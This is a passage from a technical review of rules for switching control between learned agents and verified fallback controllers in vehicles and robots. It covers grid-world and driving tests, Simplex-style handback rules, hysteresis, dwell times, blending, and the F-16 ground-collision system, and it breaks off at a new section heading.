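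The best agent to appoint can differ from one violation to the next. Suppose fog reduces agent B's chance of getting from s1 to s2 from 0.95 to 0.6. Its chance of reaching the goal falls to 0.6 × 0.83 = 0.5, so the manager should appoint agent A, even if agent A has just broken the limit. The best plan would be to use agent A in s1 and agent B in s2, which would succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.83 = 0.67. But s2 doesn't violate any limit, so this manager cannot switch agents there.

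The value equation does not include which agent broke the limit or how often. This is reasonable if the agents behave as they did in training, because the manager has already learned how often each one fails in each situation, so another violation adds no information. But the omission is a problem if an agent has changed since training. If agent A's camera has come loose, for example, its true chance of success may be close to zero, but the manager will still treat it as 0.56, even after repeated violations.

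The manager is also limited by the agents it can choose from. If both agents are likely to crash from s1, it can only appoint the less bad one. The designs engineers use for certified systems, by contrast, include a fallback with a safety guarantee.

### Tests in grid worlds

*Optimizing Risk-averse Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, by Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024), compares the manager's performance with the best possible result, a comparison that is feasible in a small grid. An agent moves one cell at a time from a start to a goal, and entering a failure cell ends the run. Training penalised some agents more strongly than others for going near failure cells, so their levels of caution range from "none" to "high". The manager intervenes when the team comes within a chosen number of steps of a failure cell.

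The score is the length of the path plus the number of interventions, so lower is better. The optimum comes from a shortest-path algorithm that adds 1 for each cell that would cause an intervention. Each team of two agents completed 50 runs in each grid at each intervention distance. The table gives the average score for some of the teams, with the optimum in brackets:

| Grid and team | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 |
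| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Angle Cliff, none and low | 9.55 (8.0) | 13.14 (12.0) | 15.0 (15.0) |
| Angle Cliff, low and medium | 8.0 (8.0) | 12.0 (12.0) | 15.0 (15.0) |
| Maze, none and low | 15.5 (15.0) | 18.5 (18.0) | 21.0 (21.0) |
| Maze, low and medium | 17.0 (15.0) | 19.0 (18.0) | 23.0 (21.0) |
| Hallways, every team | 15.0 (15.0) | 18.0 (18.0) | 24.5 (24.0) |

Most scores are at or near the optimum. The largest relative gap in Angle Cliff is 19%, for teams that include the agent with no caution. Every team without that agent scored 8.0 at distance 1, so the manager of the "none and low" team could probably have done as well by relying on its more cautious member. Fuchs and colleagues suggest that part of the gap arises because agents enter cells they rarely visited in training and step back and forth before finding the route again.

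In the Maze, by contrast, the shortfall reflects the agents' caution rather than the manager's choices. The "low", "medium" and "high" agents all take a detour around the central failure cell, so every pair scored the same, and no choice of agent could have produced the shorter path.

These tests can't show a gain in safety, because every agent already reached the goal every time when it acted alone. The managed team came close to the optimum, but it is unclear how much of this was due to the manager, because the published results don't include scores for each agent alone or for picking agents at random.

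### Tests with simulated drivers

The driving tests do include failures. Fuchs and colleagues used a two-dimensional simulator in which a car turned left, turned right or went straight on at a junction without signals. Two other vehicles crossed the junction and did not try to avoid the car unless they were following it. The team's "human" and "AI" drivers were both rule-based programs with impaired sensing. A distracted driver noticed no other vehicles. A driver at night always noticed vehicles in the headlights, but its chance of noticing others fell with distance. Another driver tended to miss vehicles of a particular colour.

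In fog, the chance of noticing a vehicle at distance x is e^(−x/τ), where τ sets how quickly that chance falls with distance. If a driver notices half of the vehicles at 20 metres, τ is about 29 metres, and the driver notices a quarter of those at 40 metres.

When one driver had no impairment, the manager learned to rely on it. With a distracted human and an unimpaired AI driver, the managed team succeeded and broke the limits about as often as the AI driver did alone. Relying on the AI driver is the right choice for that team, but it hardly tests handback, since the team gains nothing from giving control to the impaired driver.

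The more informative tests paired a human who saw poorly at night with an AI driver that missed certain colours. In one version, the managed team's success rate was over 54% higher than the better driver's alone on right turns, and over 175% higher on left turns. Compared with a manager that chose at random, the team's success rate was over 110% and 187% higher. The abstract reports performance of up to about 187% "that of the best solo agent", which, taken literally, would be a gain of only 87%. The results section gives 187% as the gain over the random manager, so the figure to use for the gain over the best solo driver is over 175%.

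These percentages also imply upper limits on the drivers' own success rates. A gain of 175% means that the managed team succeeded 2.75 times as often as the better driver. The team can't succeed more than 100% of the time, so the better driver alone succeeded in at most 36% of left turns and, by the same reasoning, at most 65% of right turns. The manager was improving on drivers who usually crashed or ran out of time on the harder task, and the gains would likely be smaller with drivers competent enough for real roads.

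Each success rate comes from 250 runs, so its margin of error is up to about 6 percentage points. The left-turn gain is far too large to be noise, although it is the largest gain among several comparisons.

The cause of the gain is less clear. Fuchs and colleagues suggest that the manager may have used the AI driver to avoid the human's errors at night, then switched to the human when a vehicle of the difficult colour came near. That would be a useful form of handback, but they report only success rates for these teams. They give the number of interventions for the distracted-driver team and omit the other teams' numbers, which they describe as similar. Low counts would be hard to interpret anyway, because a crash ends the run early and leaves less time for violations.

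A real driver who suddenly has to take over may also drive differently from one who has been driving all along, but the simulated human follows the same rules in both cases. Fuchs and colleagues leave experiments with real people to future work.

### Managers that can change the agent at any time

A manager that chooses at every step can appoint agent A in s1 and agent B in s2, and it can return control without waiting for another violation. But it may change agents too often. In *Compensating for Sensing Failures via Delegation in Human-AI Hybrid Systems*, Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2023) trained such a manager to choose between a human and an AI driver, and penalized it for frequent changes. They report that it avoided up to 26 collisions that a random manager did not, even though the random manager could change the driver as often as once a second. They also report average reward gains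 of up to 127% and 390%, but these are hard to interpret because a percentage change in reward depends on where the designer sets zero on the reward scale.

Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, make the price of a change explicit. The total cost of a run is the sum, over all time steps, of three terms:

cost of the action + cost of giving control to this agent + cost of switching from the previous agent

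The second term can represent the effort of keeping a human in control, and the third the mental load of taking or giving up control. The manager's state has to include which agent acted last, because otherwise the manager can't determine whether its next choice would switch agents.

The model is called a two-layer Markov decision process because each time step has two parts. First, the manager picks an agent, and the probability of each action depends on that agent. Then the action leads to the next state, with probabilities that depend only on the environment. Separating the two parts helps when there are many teams. If a hundred cars drive on similar roads, each manager has to learn about its own driver, but the managers can pool what they learn about the roads.

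Let W(s, A) be the expected cost from now on if agent A acts in state s and the manager chooses as well as it can afterwards, leaving out the cost of any change made now. If agent A is in control and keeping it costs nothing extra, it follows from their equations that a switch to agent B pays when:

W(s, A) − W(s, B) > cost of switching from A to B

Once agent B is in control, returning control to agent A pays when:

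W(s, B) − W(s, A) > cost of switching from B to A

Between these two conditions, the current agent keeps control. This produces hysteresis, so agent A regains control only when it is better than agent B by enough to justify the change.

The costs W also include any later switch back. Suppose a car enters fog in which human driving lowers the expected cost by 0.02 units per second compared with the automation, and each change of control costs 0.3 units. If the human will return control after the fog, the two changes cost 0.6 units, so switching is worthwhile only if the fog lasts more than 0.6/0.02 = 30 seconds. If the journey ends in the fog, there is only one change, and the threshold falls to 15 seconds.

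The switching cost can also prevent a change that would have helped. In the example with agents A and B, switching to agent B raises the chance of reaching the goal before another violation by 0.23 in s1 and by 0.13 in s2. If the switching cost is 0.15, the manager should switch in s1 but leave agent A in control in s2, even though agent B is safer there. Someone has to choose the switching cost, and if they overestimate the burden of a change, the manager will leave a worse agent in control.

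The violation-based manager of Fuchs and colleagues receives the same penalty whether it replaces the agent or reappoints it. The penalty therefore discourages violations but not switching between agents. If two agents have the same prospects, the penalty doesn't favor keeping the one already in control.

When the agents' behaviour is unknown, Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues have the manager learn it through optimistic planning. Before each run, the manager considers every description of the agents and the environment that is consistent with the data so far, and plans as if the most favourable one were true. An agent with a short record therefore tends to get control, which gives the manager more data about it. They prove that the average extra cost per step, compared with the best switching rule, approaches zero as the number of steps grows. For a single team, their bound is worse than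 that of a general-purpose algorithm, and the advantage comes from sharing data between teams.

Optimism is one way to deal with the lack of new evidence about an agent while the fallback is acting. It is risky near a hazard, because having little evidence about the agent counts in favor of returning control to it. The guarantee covers only the average over a long period and doesn't limit the harm done along the way.

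In algorithmic triage, the manager again chooses between a human and a machine at every step, but there is no switching cost. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage* (Straitouri, Singla and colleagues, 2021), the manager compares the expected cost of letting each act now, including a charge for having control, and gives control to the one with the lower expected cost, apart from some random exploration. If the machine's estimated cost is 1.00 and the human's varies between 0.99 and 1.01 between steps, control can switch every time the estimates cross. A switching cost of 0.02 each way would prevent this.

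Straitouri and colleagues train the manager and the machine in two stages to account for the effects of switching. The first stage uses records of the human driving alone. These records don't show how the human drives when control keeps changing, and the extra mental load may make their driving worse. In the second stage, the human and the machine operate together while the manager and the machine continue to learn. Because the machine learns alongside the manager, it can specialise in the situations it will receive. They report that this approach did better than several alternatives in a simulated driving task.

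However, their model assumes that the human's behaviour depends only on the current state. Unless the state records when control last changed, the manager cannot distinguish a driver who took the wheel one second ago from one who took it ten minutes ago. The second stage can learn how a person drives on average under frequent switching, but not that they drive worse in the first few seconds after taking the wheel.

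A related approach, the lazy-MDP of Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), as Fuchs and colleagues describe it, uses a policy that needs few resources by default and a more capable, more resource-intensive one only where necessary. A penalty for using the more capable policy makes control return to the default once the benefit no longer justifies the penalty. Because this penalty depends on which policy is acting, it doesn't prevent rapid switching the way a penalty on each switch does.

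### Learned switching against hand-written rules

All of these managers are more complicated than a short list of rules, and the extra complexity doesn't always help. In a student project at Delft University of Technology, *Optimizing driving entity switching of semi-automated vehicles under automation degradation*, Bakos compared learned switching with a decision tree he wrote by hand. The simulated car could leave the conditions its automation was designed for and later re-enter them. In half of the runs, the automation could also fail without warning and stay unavailable. An unfit driver, whether human or automated, had a 10% chance of an accident at each time step.

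The supervisor could do nothing, suggest a change of control, enforce one, or stop the car at the roadside. The decision tree suggested a change when the current driver was about to become unfit and the other was safe, and enforced it only after the human agreed. If no safe change was possible in time, it stopped the car. The learned switchers used a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the long-term reward of each action. One was a basic version and the other had extensions meant to improve learning. Bakos ran each policy for 5,000 episodes:

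| Policy | Ended in an accident | Reached the end | Correct emergency stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 1.3% | 17.6% | 100% |
| Basic DQN | 17.9% | 6.4% | 81% |
| Extended DQN | 2.6% | 0.08% | 57% |

The extended DQN's accident rate was only twice that of the decision tree, mainly because it stopped the car instead of finishing the run. It completed just 4 of the 5,000 runs, and most of the others presumably ended with the car at the roadside. By Bakos's definition, 43% of its emergency stops were wrong.

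It was also poor at returning control to the automation. Only 12% of the changes it enforced in that direction were necessary, meaning the human was unfit or soon would be and the automation was at low risk. The figure was 33% for the basic version and 100% for the decision tree.

Bakos tried more than 200 training runs with different rewards. The decision tree also earned more reward than the learned policies, even though he had trained those policies to maximize it. He concludes that the algorithm or the training may be at fault, and not only the reward. A better learning method might have matched the tree.

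The comparison also favours the tree because its author knew the simulator's rules and the observations were free of errors apart from the unpredicted failures. Bakos expects the tree to do badly with noisy sensors and a learned policy to do better, at least in theory, but he didn't test this. The result shows that a learned switcher can be worse than simple rules when someone understands the problem well enough to write them.

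Learning did better in a companion project by Latoškinas. *Reinforcement Learning approach for decision-making in driver control shifting for semi-autonomous driving* studied changes of control that the human driver requests. Over a million simulated runs, neither a DQN nor a hand-written decision tree made any unsafe changes. The DQN made 14 changes that counted as uncomfortable, and the tree made none.

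The perfect safety record is due largely to how the actions were designed. When either policy in Latoškinas's simulator ordered a change, a fixed formula selected the new level of automation. The formula excluded manual driving if the human was unfit and any level the automation could not provide at the time. If no level met both conditions, the car stayed at its current level. The network had to learn when to change control, suggest an alternative or prepare the driver, but it had almost no way to make an unsafe change. Bakos's network could hand control to an unfit driver and had to learn from accidents not to do so.

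## Automatic backup controllers and their rules for handback

The managers in the previous section choose among agents that may all be unreliable. Control engineers often have one fallback that is simple enough to verify and takes over automatically from an agent nobody can verify. They still need a rule for handback. The supervisor can exclude the agent for good, return control as soon as the agent's next action passes the safety check, wait for an extra safety margin or a minimum time, or return control when it predicts a benefit.

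Phan, Grosu and colleagues point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) that the choice of handback rule does not affect safety, provided the supervisor never returns control while the condition that triggered the takeover still holds. After handback, the supervisor keeps checking the agent and can take over again while the state is still recoverable, so the rule determines only how long the agent waits and how often control changes. The argument holds only if every rescue succeeds.

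### Never returning control

In the traditional Simplex architecture, as Phan and colleagues describe it, a takeover is permanent:

the fallback acts at step t if it acted at step t − 1, or if trigger(sₜ, aₜ) holds; otherwise the agent acts

Here sₜ is the state and aₜ is the action the agent proposes. Let R be the recoverable set and f(s, a) the state that follows when the system takes action a in state s. The trigger has to satisfy:

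f(s, a) ∉ R ⇒ trigger(s, a)

This applies the forward switching condition to the proposed action. As a result, a system that starts in R stays in R whatever the agent proposes. This guarantee requires an accurate f, full knowledge of the current state, and a fallback that can keep the system in R from any state in R.

In early versions of these backup controllers, a person could re-enable the agent by hand. If nobody did, a car that braked behind a stopped lorry would stay under the control of its braking routine after the lorry had gone. Phan and colleagues ran a simulated rover through a field of obstacles 10,000 times, and the trigger fired in 456 runs. If those takeovers had been permanent, the agent would have completed none of those runs.

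Permanent takeover has the advantage of requiring no evidence about whether the agent has recovered. It suits violations that reveal a lasting fault, in systems where stopping is acceptable.

### Returning control at once

Most safety filters return control much sooner. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, give their general form:

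executed action = a if Δ(s, a) > Δₘᵢₙ; otherwise the fallback's action in state s

Δ(s, a) is the safety margin of the agent's proposed action, and Δₘᵢₙ is the smallest margin the designer accepts. The filter applies the same test at every step, regardless of earlier results, so the agent regains control at the first step where its proposed action passes.

A shield is a filter of this kind that corrects any action that would violate a formal statement of what must always or never happen. Its designers derive it from that statement and a model of how the system behaves. Phan and colleagues note that shields of this type need finite sets of states and actions. A car's position and speed vary continuously, so the designers must first build a simplified finite model, and the guarantee depends on that model's accuracy.

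Recovery RL replaces the formal model with a learned safety critic. The agent acts when the critic's risk estimate Q(s, a) is below a threshold, and a recovery policy acts otherwise. Recovery RL can't guarantee safety, because the critic is unreliable in unfamiliar situations.

Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, add a second test to deal with this. Their critic estimates both the risk and how uncertain that estimate is, and the agent acts only if both are low enough:

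Q(s, a) < τ_risk and σ²(s, a) < τ_uncertainty

The uncertainty comes from three of the critic network's outputs:

σ² = β / (ν(α − 1))

The output ν measures how much evidence supports the risk estimate, while α and β describe how noisy the evidence is. With α = 3 and β = 0.4, the uncertainty is 0.1 if ν is 2, but rises to 2 if ν is 0.1. An unfamiliar action can therefore fail the check even when its estimated risk is low.

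Shithil and Liu trained the recovery policy on demonstrations in which a person steered the robot back from near-failures. They tested the method on two simulated tasks and on a real robot inserting a USB plug. They claim no formal guarantee but report 13.4% to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than with recovery-based reinforcement learning, which typically checks risk alone.

The uncertainty test could also keep the agent waiting longer than intended. The recovery policy's reward depends on the predicted risk but not on the uncertainty, so the policy might move the robot somewhere safe but unfamiliar, where the agent's proposals would keep failing the test. Training the policy to stay close to the human demonstrations should make this less likely.

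### How control chatters

Returning control at once works badly when the fallback has only just cleared the trigger. Take the earlier car with a trigger gap of v²/10 + 0.5v and a check every half second. It approaches an obstacle at 10 m/s, and the agent holds its speed whenever it has control:

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Trigger gap (m) | Who acts next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
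| 0 | 10 | 15 | 15 | Fallback |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 10.6 | 9.4 | Agent |
| 1.0 | 7.5 | 6.9 | 9.4 | Fallback |
| 1.5 | 5 | 3.8 | 5 | Fallback |
| 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 | Fallback |
| 2.5 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 | Agent |

The agent regains control after half a second and loses it half a second later. During full braking, the braking distance shrinks by a metre for every metre the car travels, so the gap minus the braking distance stays at 5 metres. The allowance for the next half second, 0.5v, falls from 5 metres to 3.75 as the car slows. The agent therefore regains control with 1.25 metres to spare, but uses up 3.75 metres before the next check.

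Checking more often makes the switching faster. With a check every tenth of a second, the trigger gap is v²/10 + 0.1v, or 11 metres at 10 m/s. The agent then regains control after a tenth of a second of braking and can lose it again after a tenth of a second at constant speed.

The car in the table still stops in time, so chattering doesn't necessarily break the safety guarantee. But *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) warns that chattering degrades performance and wears out actuators, the parts that move the machine. Half-second turns would also be unworkable if the next controller needed time to take over, as a human driver does.

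### Requiring a margin before handback

Hysteresis means setting a stricter condition for handback than for intervention. Suppose the supervisor returns control only when the gap is more than twice the trigger gap. The fallback now brakes for 1.5 seconds, until the car has slowed to 2.5 m/s with a gap of 5.6 metres, which is more than the 3.75 metres required for handback. If the agent then holds that speed, it drives for 1.5 seconds before the trigger fires again.

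Mehmood and colleagues build the margin into their function h, which for the car is the gap minus the braking distance. If λ is the most that h could fall before the next check, the supervisor intervenes when h < λ, as before, and returns control when:

h > mλ, with m greater than 1

At a steady speed v, the allowance for the agent's movement, λ, is 0.5v, so handback requires a gap of more than v²/10 + m × 0.5v. The factor m multiplies only this allowance, not the braking distance, v²/10. When there are several limits, the backup controller takes over if the threshold for any one is breached, but it hands back control only when all of them have the extra margin.

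Mehmood and colleagues state that the trigger will then not fire again for at least m checks. This holds if h can't fall faster later than it could at handback. A car that speeds up after handback can break that condition. The car is still safe, because the supervisor recalculates λ at every check, but the next takeover may come before m checks have passed.

Phan and colleagues propose a different test, in which the supervisor simulates what would happen if the agent had control for the next T steps:

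return control at step t if trigger(s′ₖ, π(s′ₖ)) is false for every k from t to t + T

Here s′ₖ is the simulated state at step k and π is the agent's current policy. A cautious agent can pass this test in a state where a reckless one fails, so the test gives some evidence about both the agent and the situation. However, the simulation gives the agent the true state, so it would not reveal that a camera misses stationary lorries.

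Phan and colleagues describe SOTER, a framework for programming safe robots, in which the supervisor returns control only if the system would stay safe for the next two steps whichever controller acted. This rule doesn't require a model to predict what the agent will do, but it makes a driver who was about to brake wait as long as one who was about to accelerate.

Phan and colleagues' simpler alternative requires the current state to be at least a distance ε from the trigger's boundary. Their printed formula uses the largest distance from the current state to any state in which the trigger would hold, which could be large even when the current state is right beside the boundary. The formula should use the smallest distance, which matches their description.

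Their rover shows how this works in practice. It has a top speed of 0.8 m/s, brakes at 1.6 m/s², and must stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle. With a further 0.01 metres for blind spots between sensors, the trigger distance is 0.21 metres plus the braking distance, which comes to 0.41 metres at top speed. Handback requires:

nearest sensor reading ≥ m × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.01

The first term is how far the rover can travel in m steps of 0.1 seconds. The next two are the required clearance and the longest braking distance. With m = 5, the total is 0.81 metres, and the trigger can't fire for the next four steps.

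A fallback that only brakes might never meet this condition, because a rover that stops 0.3 metres from an obstacle stays 0.3 metres away. The rover's fallback therefore turns to a random safe heading after stopping and drives until it has enough room. In the 456 runs with a takeover, the fallback was in control for 70,974 steps in total, an average of 15.6 seconds per run.

### Retraining the agent while it waits

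A margin reduces chattering but doesn't stop the agent from repeating its mistake. Phan and colleagues retrain the agent while the fallback is in control. The agent keeps proposing actions, and a simulator computes what each one would have led to. A learning algorithm then updates the agent, with a penalty of 20,000 for any proposal that would have triggered the fallback and a reward of 10,000 for reaching the target.

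They tested the rover's agent without its fallback on the same 1,000 starting positions after different amounts of retraining:

| Updates | Set off the trigger | Ran out of time | Reached the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

Extending the original training by 3 million steps helped less than these 71,000 updates, plausibly because retraining concentrates on situations the rover gets into. However, the average reward was slightly lower after 20,000 updates than before retraining. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the table doesn't measure how the rover would do in a new field.

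The second test used a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can push blood glucose dangerously low, and the controller can't take a dose back, so the fallback can only turn the pump off. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the agent, then ran it with the fallback and retraining 10,000 times. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none after that. They also tested the original and retrained agents without the fallback on 1,000 starting states. The original agent always reached an unrecoverable state, and the retrained one never did.

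The retrained agent's average reward was 2.9 times the original's, but most of this gain came from longer runs. The original agent's runs ended after 217 steps on average, while the retrained agent completed all 500, so the reward per step rose by only about 26%. The paper also reports 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with retraining in 250 runs.

An agent trained only on the fallback's corrections can become permanently dependent on the fallback. In a separate experiment on balancing a pendulum, Phan and colleagues replaced each unrecoverable proposal with the fallback's action and trained the agent on the replacement. The finished agent made an unrecoverable proposal in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 steps on average. It made none when they instead penalised the agent's own proposal during training.

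### Waiting a minimum time

A dwell time makes the fallback keep control for a fixed period. It comes from the theory of switched systems, in which two controllers that are each stable can become unstable together if control alternates too quickly. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, return control when:

the predicted next state is in the safe set and t ≥ t_takeover + T_d

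Their delivery robot must stay within 1 metre of its path to remain on a pavement 2 metres wide. The fallback follows the path by a simple geometric method at up to 0.5 m/s. To choose the dwell time T_d, they simulated the fallback from each of 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths. The fallback needed at most 12.45 seconds to settle on the path from the states in which it would have to take over, so they set T_d to that value.

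They then tested the combination in simulation on a track with square corners, using one fully trained agent and one whose training they had cut short:

| Controller | Largest deviation (m) | Average speed (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fallback alone | 0.539 | 0.490 |
| Fully trained agent alone | 1.375 | 0.730 |
| Fully trained agent with fallback | 0.708 | 0.492 |
| Undertrained agent alone | 2.753 | 0.805 |
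| Undertrained agent with fallback | 0.936 | 0.500 |

Both combinations respected the 1-metre limit, but they were hardly faster than the fallback alone. At 0.5 m/s, the robot covers 6.2 metres during the dwell time, most of the 7.5 or 10 metres between corners, so the agent would have had little time to drive before the next corner. On a gently curving track, the fully trained agent averaged 0.543 m/s with the fallback and 0.544 m/s without it, apparently because the supervisor did not have to intervene.

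The deviation of 0.936 metres also exceeds the 0.681-metre maximum estimated from the simulations. The 2025 paper attributes this to sharp corners that the simulated paths did not include. A dwell time taken from the same simulations could be too short for the same reason.

Even with perfect simulations, a fixed dwell time suits some situations better than others. In the car example, if the car starts at 10 m/s, a dwell time of 1.5 seconds gives the same result as requiring twice the trigger gap before handback. If the car starts at 20 m/s, the fallback takes over at a gap of 50 metres. After 1.5 seconds, the car has slowed to 12.5 m/s, the gap is 25.6 metres and the trigger gap is 21.9 metres. The agent then regains control and loses it again half a second later. A supervisor that requires twice the trigger gap would leave the fallback in control for 3 seconds.

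In their 2026 design, Jäger and colleagues replace the waiting time with a test of the robot's state:

V(x) = xᵀPx ≤ αc

Here x contains the robot's distance from the path and its heading error, and the matrix P weights them. V decreases as the fallback brings the robot back to the path. The number c sets the boundary of the region in which this decrease has been proved, and α, between 0 and 1, makes the handback region smaller.

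The paper argues that repeated switching cannot destabilise the robot inside this region, so no dwell time is needed. That seems too strong, because the proof covers only the fallback controller, and V may rise again as soon as the uncertified agent takes control. The trigger therefore still has to protect the robot after handback.

In simulation, setting α to 0.8, 0.9 or 1 had no systematic effect on how far the robot strayed. Even at α = 1 there was hysteresis, because the handback region lay well inside the region in which the fallback could recover the robot.

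How far ahead the supervisor predicted before taking over mattered much more. In tests with injected faults, the physical robot exceeded the 1-metre limit in every configuration when the supervisor predicted 1 or 5 control steps ahead, once by more than 10 metres. Predicting 10 steps ahead (half a second) still allowed deviations of 1.04 and 1.11 metres when the supervisor could choose between two fallbacks. Only predicting 15 steps ahead kept every deviation below 0.7 metres. One step was enough in theory and in a simulation that used the same simplified equations as the proof, but the real robot did not follow those equations closely.

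On an urban test track with a learned agent and a 12-step prediction, the fallback took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. There were only three runs, and the figures leave out takeovers at the start and end of the route. The robots and fallbacks differ from those of 2025, so the change in handback rule can't explain the whole difference from a 12.45-second wait. But one false alarm shows the advantage of testing the state. A jump in the planned path caused a takeover that lasted one 0.05-second control step, whereas the older rule would have kept control from the agent for more than 12 seconds after the same error.

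### Returning control when it is expected to help

None of the conditions so far weighs what the agent would achieve with control against the cost of switching. Dynamic Simplex, a design by Luo and colleagues, plans switches in both directions. In general, a planner of this kind returns control when:

expected value if the agent acts now − expected value if the fallback continues > switching cost

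This resembles the rule of Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues, with a fallback as one of the two agents. The values must again account for later changes of control.

Suppose a fallback drives a delivery robot at 0.5 m/s and the agent drives it at 0.8 m/s, but the agent always loses control to the fallback at sharp corners. Each change of control adds a 2-second delay. If the next corner is d metres away, the agent saves d/0.5 − d/0.8 = 0.75d seconds on the way there, but the handback and the next takeover add 4 seconds. Handback therefore saves time overall only if the corner is more than 5.3 metres away. A rule that tests only the present margin would return control just before the corner, and a fixed dwell time might expire there.

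The planner's model has to include the corner and predict how the agent will handle it. If the model overestimates the agent, the planner will return control too often. Maximizing expected value also permits a small chance of a serious accident if it saves enough time. A planner that has to guarantee safety therefore needs a separate trigger that it cannot override.

### Blending instead of switching

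All of these rules change the controller abruptly, and in some systems the change itself does harm. Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, cite a study of heart pacemakers in which a switch between controllers could make the heart rate jump from 65 to 120 beats per minute and leave the patient dizzy. The alternative is to combine the two controllers' actions:

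executed action = (1 − w) × agent's action + w × fallback's action

The weight w rises towards 1 as danger increases and falls back towards 0 as the danger passes, so handback is gradual. Ramakrishna and colleagues used reinforcement learning to choose the weights for a small car that combined steering from a neural network and a conventional lane-detection program. They report that the car left its track 60% less often than with the neural network alone and drove faster. However, they limit the method to soft constraints, which the system may violate for a penalty.

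Cao and colleagues calculate the weight in AutoSafe, their method for learning with a fallback. Suppose the agent's proposals vary, and their safety margin has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The fallback's action has margin Δ_safe. If the margin changes in proportion as one action blends into the other, a cautious estimate of the blended margin is:

(1 − w)(μ − zσ) + wΔ_safe

The number z sets the caution and is 1.645 for a 5% risk with normally distributed margins. The smallest weight that keeps this estimate from being negative is:

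w = (zσ − μ) / (Δ_safe − μ + zσ)

If the result is negative, the agent needs no help and w is 0. With σ = 0.5 and Δ_safe = 2, an agent with an average margin of 1 keeps full control. The fallback gets a weight of 0.24 at an average margin of 0.2, and 0.48 at −1. The blend also reduces the random variation in the agent's actions, so the agent explores less when close to danger.

The assumption about proportional change can fail badly. If the agent wants to pass an obstacle on the left and the fallback wants to pass it on the right, either action is safe, but an equal blend steers into the obstacle. Jäger and colleagues (2026) also warn that two controllers can cancel each other out and hold the system in a state that neither was designed to reach. The agent would then have partial control indefinitely. AutoSafe also allows a hard check on particular actions, which makes it more defensible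 than blending alone but brings back some of the abrupt switching.

### Reward and falls during learning

Cao and colleagues give another reason for blending. When a filter completely replaces the agent's action, what happens next no longer depends on what the agent proposed, so the agent learns little about how to avoid the next intervention. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) keeps the abrupt switch and changes what the agent learns from it.

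Their simulated legged robots lose control when their height or tilt strays too far from an upright stance:

the fallback acts if D(s) > d; the agent acts if D(s) ≤ d

The agent regains control as soon as the robot re-enters the permitted region, where its distance from the stance, D(s), is within the limit d. This rule has no hysteresis, so if the robot leaves again at once, a new intervention begins. The limit d increases during training, which gives the agent more freedom as it improves.

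The learning algorithm updates the agent only on actions the agent took itself. The results of each rescue still count towards the run's reward, so the agent can learn that some actions lead to trouble. Another term trains it to copy the fallback's actions, but only from successful rescues.

Daneshmand and colleagues compared the number of falls during training under SafeExplorer with the number under proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning method, used without a fallback. SafeExplorer had 255 times fewer falls on a robot called HalfCheetah, 43 times fewer on a four-legged robot called Ant, and 21 times fewer on a model of the Unitree Go1, a commercial robot dog. Its final reward matched or exceeded that of PPO on all three.

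The comparison starts with a fallback already trained for each robot, and the headline figures don't count any falls from that training. All the results come from simulation.

The Ant's fallback was much less reliable than the others, with 8.7% of its interventions ending in a fall. If interventions are independent, the chance of at least one fall in ten is about 60%. On HalfCheetah, the fall rate was less than a fortieth as high, so the chance is about 2%. The same rule of immediate handback is therefore acceptable on HalfCheetah but much riskier on Ant. SafeExplorer still reached the researchers' reward threshold on Ant in all ten training runs, while the five comparison methods never did. Copying successful rescues appears to have been important, since removing this step lowered the reward considerably.

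These rewards measure the agent and the fallback together, and Daneshmand and colleagues expect the fallback to remain active after training. They prove a limit on how much the agent's reward could change if the fallback were removed, but the limit is informative only if the agent alone would rarely leave the permitted region. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent would have to spend less than 1% of its time outside the region, with earlier time counting more.

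### An immediate handback in service: the F-16

US Air Force F-16s began receiving Auto GCAS, the ground collision system that rescued the unconscious pilot in 2016, in autumn 2014. In this case the agent is a human pilot and the fallback is the automatic pull-up. The pull-up is meant to end as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain, so its handback rule is one of those that return control at once.

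The car in the earlier example chatters under such a rule, but the aircraft is less likely to. Braking leaves the car still moving towards the obstacle, with only a small safety margin. The pull-up changes the aircraft's direction, so it is no longer diving by the time its path clears the ground, and the pilot would have to start another dive to set off the trigger again. How much hysteresis a system needs therefore depends partly on the state the fallback leaves it in.

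Returning control early also suits the purpose of the aircraft. A fighter pilot may be flying low on purpose, and a system that kept control for another ten seconds after the danger passed could ruin the manoeuvre or create a new hazard. The designers limited unnecessary takeovers mainly by starting the recovery late, within the 1.5 seconds that their tests with pilots had suggested. In the 2016 incident, the pilot was also warned first. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a cockpit voice called out "altitude, altitude" just before the aircraft passed 11,000 feet, and the system took over at around 9,000 feet. The aircraft was falling at more than 900 feet per second on average, so a conscious pilot would have had about two seconds to respond.

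This pilot could not respond to the warning or to his instructor, who ordered him three times over the radio to recover. The rescue is strong evidence that the takeover can work when the agent is completely incapacitated. It is weaker evidence for the handback rule, because a single rescue can't show how often pilots are fit to fly when they regain control. Hobbs and colleagues caution that such systems still require some confidence in the agent. Auto GCAS relies on pilots being fit to fly nearly all the time, which is a reasonable assumption about trained pilots but not about an undertrained robot.

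## Returning control from a human operator to a robot policy

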